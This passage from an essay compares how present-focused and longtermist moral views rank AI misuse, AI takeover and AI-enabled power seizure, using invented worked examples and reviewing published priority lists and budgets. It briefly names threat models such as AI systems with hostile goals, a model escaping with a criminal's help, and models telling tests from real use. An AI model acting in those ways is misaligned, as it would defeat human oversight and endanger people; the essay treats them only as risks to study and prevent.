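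The tool also shows how each rule responds to larger long-term benefits. The Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project to raise public awareness of existential threats, did poorly at first under averaging, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made the benefits of success ten times as large, averaging and Nash bargaining favoured the fund, but approval voting still didn't. Delegates who counted only people now alive gave it the same score as before. The projects and scores are invented for teaching, so these results are better evidence about the rules than about where money should go.

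A newer model from Rethink Priorities, launched in May 2026 to guide real donations, combines 14 worldviews. Replying to a question about the model, the organisation acknowledged that projects that prevent existential catastrophes score very high if effects more than 500 years away get any meaningful weight. Those effects get no weight under some of the 14 worldviews, which limits their influence on the final allocation.

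Carla could treat the choice of rule as uncertain too and assign credences to the rules, but she would then need another rule to combine them.

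## Finding out whether ethics or probability drives the ranking

Carla needs a rule for combining the two valuations only if they disagree, and whether they disagree depends partly on the probabilities. To find out how much, she can change the moral view and the probabilities one at a time, keeping the other fixed, and check which changes can reverse the ranking while staying within the range that informed people defend.

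### Testing misuse against takeover

In the worked example, changing only the moral view reverses the ranking. Misuse causes 21% more expected deaths than takeover, but takeover destroys 40 times as much of the future's value.

Ana's ranking is much more sensitive to the probabilities than Ben's. Ana puts takeover first once the chance that it kills everyone rises from 0.5% to just above 0.6%, because 0.605% of 8 billion people is 48.4 million. Ben puts misuse first only if the total probability of takeover falls more than 40-fold, from 1.5% to below 0.0375%. The table assumes that the probabilities of lethal takeovers and takeovers with survivors change in the same proportion, and that the misuse probabilities stay fixed.

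| Total chance of a takeover | Ana ranks first | Ben ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0375% | Misuse | Misuse |
| 0.0375% to 1.8% | Misuse | Takeover |
| Above 1.8% | Takeover | Takeover |

Ethics decides the order only in the middle row, but informed people give probability estimates that fall in all three rows. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. If Carla takes both extremes seriously, probability can reverse Ben's ranking as well as Ana's.

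The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gives a narrower, more useful range. The worried group's forecast of 20% would fall in the bottom row and the sceptics' 0.12% in the middle row, though the match is rough because these are forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100. On these figures, ethics affects the ranking for a sceptic but not for someone who is already worried.

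But someone who is sceptical about takeover may also be sceptical about pandemics, and if both probabilities fall tenfold, neither ranking changes. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the experts thought AI was much more dangerous than engineered pathogens. The gap was so large that Ana and Ben would both rank AI first on the experts' figures, even if every pathogen catastrophe the experts expected killed everyone. The AI forecasts included some misuse, so they don't settle whether misuse or takeover ranks higher.

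The test gives a different result for power seizure. Even if a seizure were certain, it would cause only 10 million deaths in the example, so no probability could move it to the top of Ana's ranking. Anyone who wants her to put it first has to argue about ethics or about how many people such regimes kill. Ben would put it first if he raised its probability from 2% to about 4.7%, so evidence about how likely a seizure is could change his ranking.

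### The claim that the moral choice rarely matters

Some writers think the moral disagreement rarely affects what people should do. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, argued that longtermists and thoughtful people who plan for the next century reach different conclusions "pretty rarely". If unaligned AI arrives within a few decades, it could kill most of his readers and everyone they know, so they have reason to prevent that whatever they think about people in the year 30,000.

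To make longtermists disagree with people focused on the present, Alexander had to imagine a choice between saving a billion people from poverty for certain and preventing a nuclear war with a 1% chance of killing 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people now alive, but a longtermist would prevent the war. He doubted anyone would ever face such a choice. In practice, he argued, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is equivalent to saving about 7,000 lives, which the best health charities could do for $30 million. He thought spending $30 million on existential risk would probably reduce it by much more than one in a million.

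Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who doesn't really consider himself a longtermist, made a similar argument in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022). He thought the main priorities of the effective altruism movement could be justified just by believing that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* also argues that reducing existential risk seems important even without any big philosophical ideas.

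These arguments work best when the risk is high. Nanda wrote that the moral claims he set aside could matter much more to someone who rejected his probabilities. Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* that he cares about extinction risks mostly because he thinks they are very large and very neglected, and that he is less convinced people should work on them if they are very small. A commenter on Alexander's post noted that a longtermist could still put AI first if the risk over 30 years was only 0.1%, but that this would be far less clear to someone who discounted the future at 5% a year.

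Alexander and Nanda were also asking whether people should work on existential risk at all, which is easier to agree on than how to rank the risks. Nanda acknowledged that the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone matters a lot to longtermists, and said he cared less about it himself. In the worked example, that difference explains much of Ana and Ben's disagreement about misuse.

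Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested the claim by estimating what it costs to save one person now alive. For AI, he assumed that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk:

$$\frac{\$3\text{ billion}}{8\text{ billion} \times 10\% \times 1\%} = \$375.$$

| Work | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Preventing AI catastrophe | $375 |
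| Animal welfare, converted to human lives | $450 |
| Preventing biological catastrophe | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health charities | $4,500 |

Lifland's estimates put AI safety first, at a twelfth of the cost of global health, but he thought many of them could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. He concluded that putting existential risk far ahead of everything else may require caring about future people. One commenter expected later donations to achieve a tenth to a hundredth as much as the first billion dollars, which could eliminate AI safety's advantage. Another pointed out that a risk spread across the century threatens fewer people now alive than the calculation assumes.

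The nuclear and biological figures are also hard to compare because they assume different costs for removing 1% of the risk. The $1,000 for biological work implies a cost of about $2.4 billion, partly to allow for the smaller pandemics it would prevent, while the nuclear figure assumes $25 billion. If the costs were equal, preventing nuclear war would cost about an eighth as much per present life saved as preventing an engineered pandemic that killed everyone. This could matter for structural change, since one of its main dangers is a nuclear war that leaves survivors.

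Alexander replied that his own view rested on the idea that human extinction "would be extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland noted that the original post didn't include this idea. The idea is a moral premise that goes beyond counting deaths, so it weakens the claim that people need no such premise.

### When the views agree on the risk but not on the response

Even if Ana comes to think takeover is likely enough to rank first, she and Ben could still disagree about which safeguards to build, how long to delay AI and how much people now alive should give up.

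Refuges are the clearest example of a safeguard that only Ben would want. Shulman and Thornley call them a "pure longtermist good", because they would save very few people in a catastrophe but might allow humanity to recover. Suppose a refuge for 10,000 people would let humanity survive half of the pandemics that would otherwise cause extinction. If the chance of such a pandemic is 0.01%, the refuge saves, in expectation, half the life of one person now alive. For Ben, it protects 0.005% of the future, as much as the $10 billion programme against lethal takeover does.

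They would disagree even more about timing. If Ana counts the benefits of AI as 40 extra years of life per person, she accepts a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of takeover by about 39%. If Ben expects 100 trillion future lives of 70 years each, the risk of takeover represents an expected loss of about 98 trillion years of life to him. People now alive would still lose 2.5 billion years of life from the delay, but Ben would accept it if it lowered the risk by about 0.003%, as long as waiting did no other damage.

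The acceptable cost differs too. Shulman and Thornley say that a government following strong longtermism might pay researchers high salaries not to develop technologies with even a tiny risk, or build colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. To fund this, it might cut social security, medical care and parks. They argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

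The argument depends on steeply diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Suppose also that safer research would halve the first chance and monitoring wastewater would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more.

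Ben can accept this arithmetic and still want both measures at almost any price, because 0.25% of 100 trillion lives is 250 billion. Diminishing returns mean the two policies leave similar levels of risk, but he still places enormous value on the small difference. It is harder for him to dismiss Shulman and Thornley's other reason for restraint. They think longtermists have a moral duty to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and should try to persuade people to pay for refuges voluntarily. If each American agreed to pay $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

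In a reply to Alexander, William MacAskill called any agreement between the two views "very fragile". People who join the cause because AI might kill them could leave it if AI progress slows and the danger seems more distant. Or they might decide that the chance of a very long and happy life justifies the risk, and push for faster progress. They might also neglect a future in which developers solve alignment but someone uses AI to lock in bad values, which MacAskill thinks could account for much of the value at stake. Another commenter added that longtermists need to bring the risk down permanently, while someone concerned only with people now alive needs it to stay low for their lifetimes.

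### The value of extra effort

Carla also needs to know how much of each risk her money would remove. Suppose a given sum would remove 10% of the risk from misuse but only 1% of the risk from takeover.

| Result | Work on misuse | Work on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented | 4.84 million | 0.4 million |
| Share of the future's value protected | 0.0035% | 0.014% |

For Ana, work on misuse does about 12 times as much good as work on takeover, while for Ben, work on takeover still does four times as much. Ben would switch to misuse only if the money could remove a share of misuse risk more than 40 times as large as the share of takeover risk it could remove. Ana would switch to takeover if the share of takeover risk it could remove were just over 21% larger than the share of misuse risk.

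Existing cost estimates are too rough to settle Ana's choice. Lifland starts with a paper that implies removing 1% of biological risk would cost $250 billion, but his preferred figure implies about $2.4 billion. His figure for AI is $3 billion. If Carla treats the biological risk as misuse and the AI risk as takeover, Ana should fund work against takeover under the $250 billion estimate and work against misuse under the $2.4 billion estimate. Ben should fund work against takeover under either estimate.

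Ben's choice between takeover and power seizure is closer, because work on power seizure would need to be only about 2.3 times as effective as work on takeover. That could easily be true if few people have worked on preventing AI-enabled coups and the cheapest measures are still available. A small difference in what the money can achieve would then matter more to him than further argument about the value of future lives.

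### Safeguards that work against several sources

Carla may be able to avoid the choice by funding a safeguard that reduces several risks at once. Strong security around a model's weights makes it harder for terrorists to steal the model, for the model to escape with a criminal's help, and for insiders to copy it for use in a coup. Screening DNA orders could stop a terrorist, or an AI system acting on its own, from obtaining a pathogen.

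Suppose a security programme would reduce each of the three risks by 3%, while the best specialised programme for any one risk would reduce that risk by 4% for the same money. The security programme would prevent about 2.7 million expected deaths, compared with 1.9 million for the specialised work on misuse. It would also protect 0.061% of the future's value, compared with 0.056% for the specialised work on takeover. Ana and Ben would both choose the security programme, so Carla wouldn't need to decide between them. With the example's numbers, they would both choose a shared safeguard whenever it was at least 69% as effective against each risk as the best specialised work.

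After paying for the shared safeguards, she still has to rank the remaining risks. Each new measure may also achieve less because of the ones already in place, as with safer research and wastewater monitoring.

The moral view matters more when a safeguard reduces one risk but increases another. Bostrom warns that the system for enforcing a worldwide ban on frontier AI could eventually lead to some form of global totalitarianism. Suppose a ban halved the chance of takeover but doubled the chance of a lasting regime. By Ana's count, the ban would prevent 20 million expected deaths and cause 200,000. By Ben's measure, it would save an expected 0.7% of the future's value and lose 0.6%. He would oppose the ban if he thought the regime would destroy more than 35% of the future's value instead of 30%.

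### Whether moral views shape the probabilities

The test treats ethics and probability as separate, but people's views on one may influence their views on the other. Someone who has spent a career protecting the far future might overestimate the chance of takeover because a high estimate makes the career seem worthwhile. Someone who hopes AI will cure their illness might underestimate it. Lifland is similarly wary when AI safety researchers give high estimates of how much extra effort in their field can achieve, because believing in the work may help them stay motivated and because the people who choose it are not a random sample.

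No one seems to have directly tested whether longtermists give higher probabilities of takeover, though it would be fairly easy to do. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire, the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, that measures how much people prioritise future generations. Researchers could give it to a large group of forecasters and compare their scores with their estimates for takeover. They should also ask about risks that matter less to longtermists, such as a pandemic with many survivors, to check whether high scorers simply expect more disasters of every kind.

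The indirect evidence is weak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement, where longtermism is common. But the organisers chose participants because they disagreed about AI, so the gap between the two groups' estimates doesn't show that longtermism caused the higher ones.

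The institute also found other explanations for the disagreement. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the worried group started from the many cases in which humans had driven less intelligent species to extinction. The sceptics also trusted long theoretical arguments less. When the institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. If the worried group had exaggerated the danger to suit its ethics, one might expect a large gap on this question too. The institute still considers motivated reasoning a possible reason eight weeks of discussion changed so few minds.

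Moral views and probabilities could also be correlated without motivated reasoning. Participants in both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds about AI. The institute thinks this is probably because they trusted their peers' reasoning. People who joined a community for its ethics could then adopt its forecasts too. But someone can give a high estimate without being much of a longtermist, as Nanda does with 10–20%.

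Carla can guard against bias by repeating the test with probabilities from people who reject the valuation she is using. She can also use the thresholds to judge how much bias would matter. Ben's ranking would stay the same even if his ethics had led him to overestimate the chance of takeover by a factor of 30, but Ana's would change if she had underestimated the chance of a lethal takeover by 18%.

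## Reading the values behind published rankings

Ana and Ben can test their rankings because they know every number used in them. Published lists of AI risks rarely include such numbers, so a reader has to work out what each list measures before asking whether its order would change under another moral view.

A ranking depends first on its unit of harm, because a list ordered by deaths gives no weight to a takeover in which nobody dies. A list can also have two time horizons, one for when a catastrophe might start and another for how long its effects count. A forecast of takeovers before 2035 could be useful to either Ana or Ben, since Ben's extra concern is what happens afterwards. It also matters whether the authors separate extinction from disasters with survivors, and whether they state a moral view. Some lists are not rankings, and others rank opportunities to help instead of harms.

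### 80,000 Hours' list of problems

80,000 Hours, which helps people find careers that do good, publishes an unusually explicit ranking. Its core problems, in order, are loss of control of AI, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health, and climate change. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes the first three as nearly tied.

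If engineered pandemics represent misuse, the top three in the 80,000 Hours ranking are in Ben's order. The organization's stated ethics also fit, since it lists its view that all future generations matter among the most important and controversial reasons for its ranking.

The order alone would be poor evidence of those ethics, because the list ranks problems by how much good an additional person can do, which depends on how large, neglected and solvable each problem is. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) put AI-enabled power grabs near the top while admitting uncertainty about how likely or severe they could be. The organisation thought power grabs might deserve more attention than AI takeover, partly because they are more neglected. It estimated that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, but only tens work directly on preventing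 people from using AI to concentrate power.

How neglected a risk is can change the order under either valuation. Suppose 1,000 people work on takeover and 50 on power seizure, and that doubling the number of people working on a risk halves the share of it that one more person removes. In the worked example, an extra person working on power seizure then does almost nine times as much good by Ben's measure as one working on takeover. By Ana's death count, the extra person working on takeover does ten times as much good as the one working on power seizure. But if Ana includes lost benefits of 40 years per person, the one working on power seizure does about six times as much good. Someone who gives no weight to future generations could therefore also rank power seizure above takeover.

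80,000 Hours applies part of the reversal test to its own ranking. If it stopped counting future generations and animals but still expected transformative AI as soon as 2030, it thinks risks from AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top because they threaten people alive today. If it also gave up its views on AI, its focus on catastrophes and its willingness to support work with very uncertain results, global health might rank first.

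That answer treats AI and biological risks as a group. The order within the group could still change, because misuse causes 242 times as many expected deaths as power seizure in the worked example.

80,000 Hours treats survivors less consistently. It agrees with Parfit that a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of people, but its case for prioritizing pandemics relies mostly on death tolls. It estimates that a pandemic killing more than 100 million people in the next century is about as likely as a large nuclear war or more than 6°C of warming, and says an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of the population. Ben would also need to know the chance that the survivors never recover. In the worked example, takeover causes 40 times as much long-term loss as misuse, so he would rank pandemics and takeover nearly equally only if pandemics were much easier to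 prevent or much more likely to end in permanent ruin.

80,000 Hours equates reducing the chance of a risk that could kill everyone "by 1%" with saving the lives of about 80 million people now alive. That is right if the risk falls by one percentage point. Cutting a 5% risk by a hundredth of its size, to 4.95%, would save 4 million.

Labels can also mislead, because one risk can fall under two of them. "Catastrophic AI misuse" comes last in a separate group of emerging priorities on the 80,000 Hours website's menu, but that doesn't necessarily mean 80,000 Hours worries little about misuse. A pathogen that terrorists designed with AI would also belong under engineered pandemics, which is in the top three.

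Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes an older version of the ranking, from 2016, that was easier to test. It used numerical scores, with a two-point gap meaning a tenfold difference, and rated AI risk more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries. The scores may have been far too precise, but readers could vary the assumptions in a quiz.

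Agreement between rankings also may not be independent evidence. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a forum discussion, includes a description of the organisation's regular surveys of domain experts and general advisers "who share our values". Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours called Forethought's research one of the main influences on the new ranking. If both organisations put power concentration near the top, a reader shouldn't count that as two separate findings.

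### Coefficient Giving's budgets

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, shows its priorities mainly through how it divides its money. Its website has an updated version of Karnofsky's case for worldview diversification, with four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The organisation generally divides money among them by how credible it finds each one, without converting everything to a single measure of value.

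Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, compared with $30 million and $65 million for biosecurity. AI received between five and six times as much in both years, but this doesn't mean the funder considers an AI takeover five times as bad as a pandemic. Some of the security work could also reduce misuse and power seizure, and the organisation says staff time is the main limit on its growth.

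Even a perfect record of spending would not show how large the risks are. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to make an extra dollar do about the same good within causes and sometimes across them, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If it succeeded, the last dollar spent on AI safety would do about as much good as the last dollar spent on biosecurity, however much each cause received in total.

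Budgets can also change much faster than moral views. In that letter, published in March 2026, the chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Later in 2026, the organisation was on track to commit more than $1 billion, almost three times the 2025 figure. It attributed the urgency to forecasts that transformative AI would arrive sooner and to a possible wave of new donors, neither of which concerns whose harm counts.

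Global health spending rose too. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase from $175 million. The organisation calls this a one-off surge, driven mainly by the expectation that other donors will give more later, so its similar spending on AI and global health isn't strong evidence that it divides money evenly between future and present people. AI forecasts were a secondary reason for spending more on people now alive. If advanced AI goes well, the world may become much richer and need less health charity, so donors should spend sooner.

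Two of its leaders gave different reasons for the same decision. One saw GiveWell's evidence-backed grants as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification, while the other thought the ordinary cost-effectiveness comparison already accounted for the grants' advantages. An outsider who saw only the grant couldn't tell these views apart.

In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving says it now wants each $100 spent on global health to save at least one year of healthy life. That threshold can help test the AI grants. The programme against lethal takeover in the worked example would fail, because it costs $625 per life-year saved among people now alive. Lifland estimates that AI safety saves a life for $375, or about $9 per year if each person has 40 years left, which would pass easily. If Lifland is right, a funder that ignored future generations could make the same AI grants.

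Coefficient Giving's general definition of a catastrophe, in *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, includes any risk of "severe or even irreversible harm" on a global scale, such as a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Ana and Ben could both use that definition, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Longterm Wiki's copy of the AI fund's page lists misuse, accidents and loss of control without ranking them.

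### Numbered and unranked lists

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI on 26 January 2026. The headline of Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. He numbers five dangers:

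1. The AI systems might have hostile goals.
2. Terrorists might use them for destruction.
3. A dictator or company might use them to seize power.
4. They might disrupt the economy.
5. The speed of change might destabilise society.

Amodei numbers the dangers in the order of his argument, so the numbers aren't a ranking. For the second danger, he assumes that the systems obey instructions, which sets the first aside. For the fourth, he assumes that none of the first three has happened. He also writes that nothing in the essay should convey certainty "or even likelihood", and he gives no probabilities that readers could use to weight the dangers.

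Amodei's ethics are hard to infer from this framing. A national security adviser would want to prevent the death of every citizen whether or not future generations count. Amodei also rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, but his reason is that it causes a political backlash. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified if the evidence of danger improves. Ben could agree with all of this without giving the future any less weight.

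80,000 Hours quotes Amodei as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Ana and Ben could both accept that number and still disagree about which futures count as that bad.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts and makes no specific policy recommendations. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use comes first and fills about 26 pages, twice as many as either of the others. But loss of control, which comes under malfunctions, gets slightly more space than biological and chemical risks. Neither comparison shows which danger the writers consider worse.

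A review of evidence will have more to report about harms that have already happened. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, notes that criminals already use AI for scams and cyberattacks, while expert views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely.

Omissions can be just as misleading. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other work such as that of a United Nations panel. Its contents page has no separate entry for power seizure, but Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, two of the three researchers behind *AI-enabled coups*, are in the writing group and presumably consider the subject important.

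AI companies' safety frameworks describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. That year, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies may give misuse so much attention partly because they can test for it, while loss of control is harder to test for when models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use. The law can also affect what companies cover, since a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices that had been voluntary.

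Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of Google DeepMind's plan partly because a developer can do little about them. A reader can't tell from that choice whether the team values future people as Ben does.

### Critics of the focus on catastrophe

Some AI researchers think lists like these rest on a mistaken premise. Yann LeCun has called worries about extinction "preposterous" and argues that engineers can make AI safe. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites him and names Gary Marcus, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell as other sceptics. In 2015, Ng compared worrying about AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

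These objections are mainly about facts. LeCun thinks the danger is very unlikely, and Ng's comparison suggests that it is too remote to deserve attention yet. Someone could agree with either of them and still care as much as Ben does about future generations.

LeCun has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he claimed that systems like ChatGPT would never be able to tell you what happens to an object on a table when you push the table, but they now handle such questions easily. This is a reason to doubt his forecasts of what AI can do, but it is much weaker evidence about whether engineers can make capable systems safe.

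Amodei shares some of the sceptics' doubts. He thinks people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat theoretical stories turn out to be wrong, and he rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. But he considers misalignment a real risk, because systems already behave in strange ways their developers didn't intend.

80,000 Hours says its case could fail if AI speeds up AI research less than expected, if shortages of computing power or data slow progress, or if some essential work continues to need people. It accepts that if AI changed the world slowly, the risks would probably be lower and society would adapt more easily. It still thinks a chance of around 10% that AI transforms the world rapidly would be enough to justify preparing.

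Ana and Ben could both agree to prepare but disagree about what should come first. Suppose the worked example's probabilities for takeover and power seizure apply only if AI transforms the world rapidly. Misuse keeps its original probabilities, because even a narrow system that is good at biology could help someone make a weapon. With a 10% chance of rapid change, the total probability of takeover falls from 1.5% to 0.15%. Ana now expects 4 million deaths from takeover and 48.4 million from misuse. Ben still expects more long-term loss from takeover, four times as much as from misuse. He would put misuse first only if the chance of rapid change were below 2.5%.

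A sceptic who is nearly certain that AI will develop slowly can reject Ben's ranking on factual grounds alone. For someone who sees a 10% chance of fast development, the ranking still depends on ethics.

The disagreement is also partly about how to act under uncertainty. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people prefer problems where they can be more confident of making a difference. Someone with this preference might accept the 10% chance, value future people as Ben does, and still fund vaccines because their benefits are easier to measure.

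### A checklist for publishing a ranking

80,000 Hours comes closest to giving readers what they need, because it states its moral assumptions and says what would change if it gave them up. But its list doesn't give the probabilities that would let readers repeat the comparison. Anyone who publishes a ranking of AI risks should:

1. List each outcome separately, with the number of deaths, the condition of any survivors and who holds power afterwards. Put overlapping scenarios, such as a pathogen that terrorists design with AI, under one risk source only.
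2. Specify whose harm counts. Explain whether this includes future people who would live badly, future people who would never exist, and benefits that people now alive would miss.
3. Give a probability for each outcome, the period it covers and who estimated it. A range is better than no number.
4. Explain the rule for combining moral views. If the list ranks work instead of harm, also explain how cost, neglect and the chance of success affect the order.
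5. Report the smallest changes that would reverse the order. Ana, for example, could write: "I rank misuse first, but I would rank takeover first if I thought the chance of a takeover that kills everyone was above 0.605% instead of 0.5%, or if I counted more than 4.7 years of lost benefits per person."
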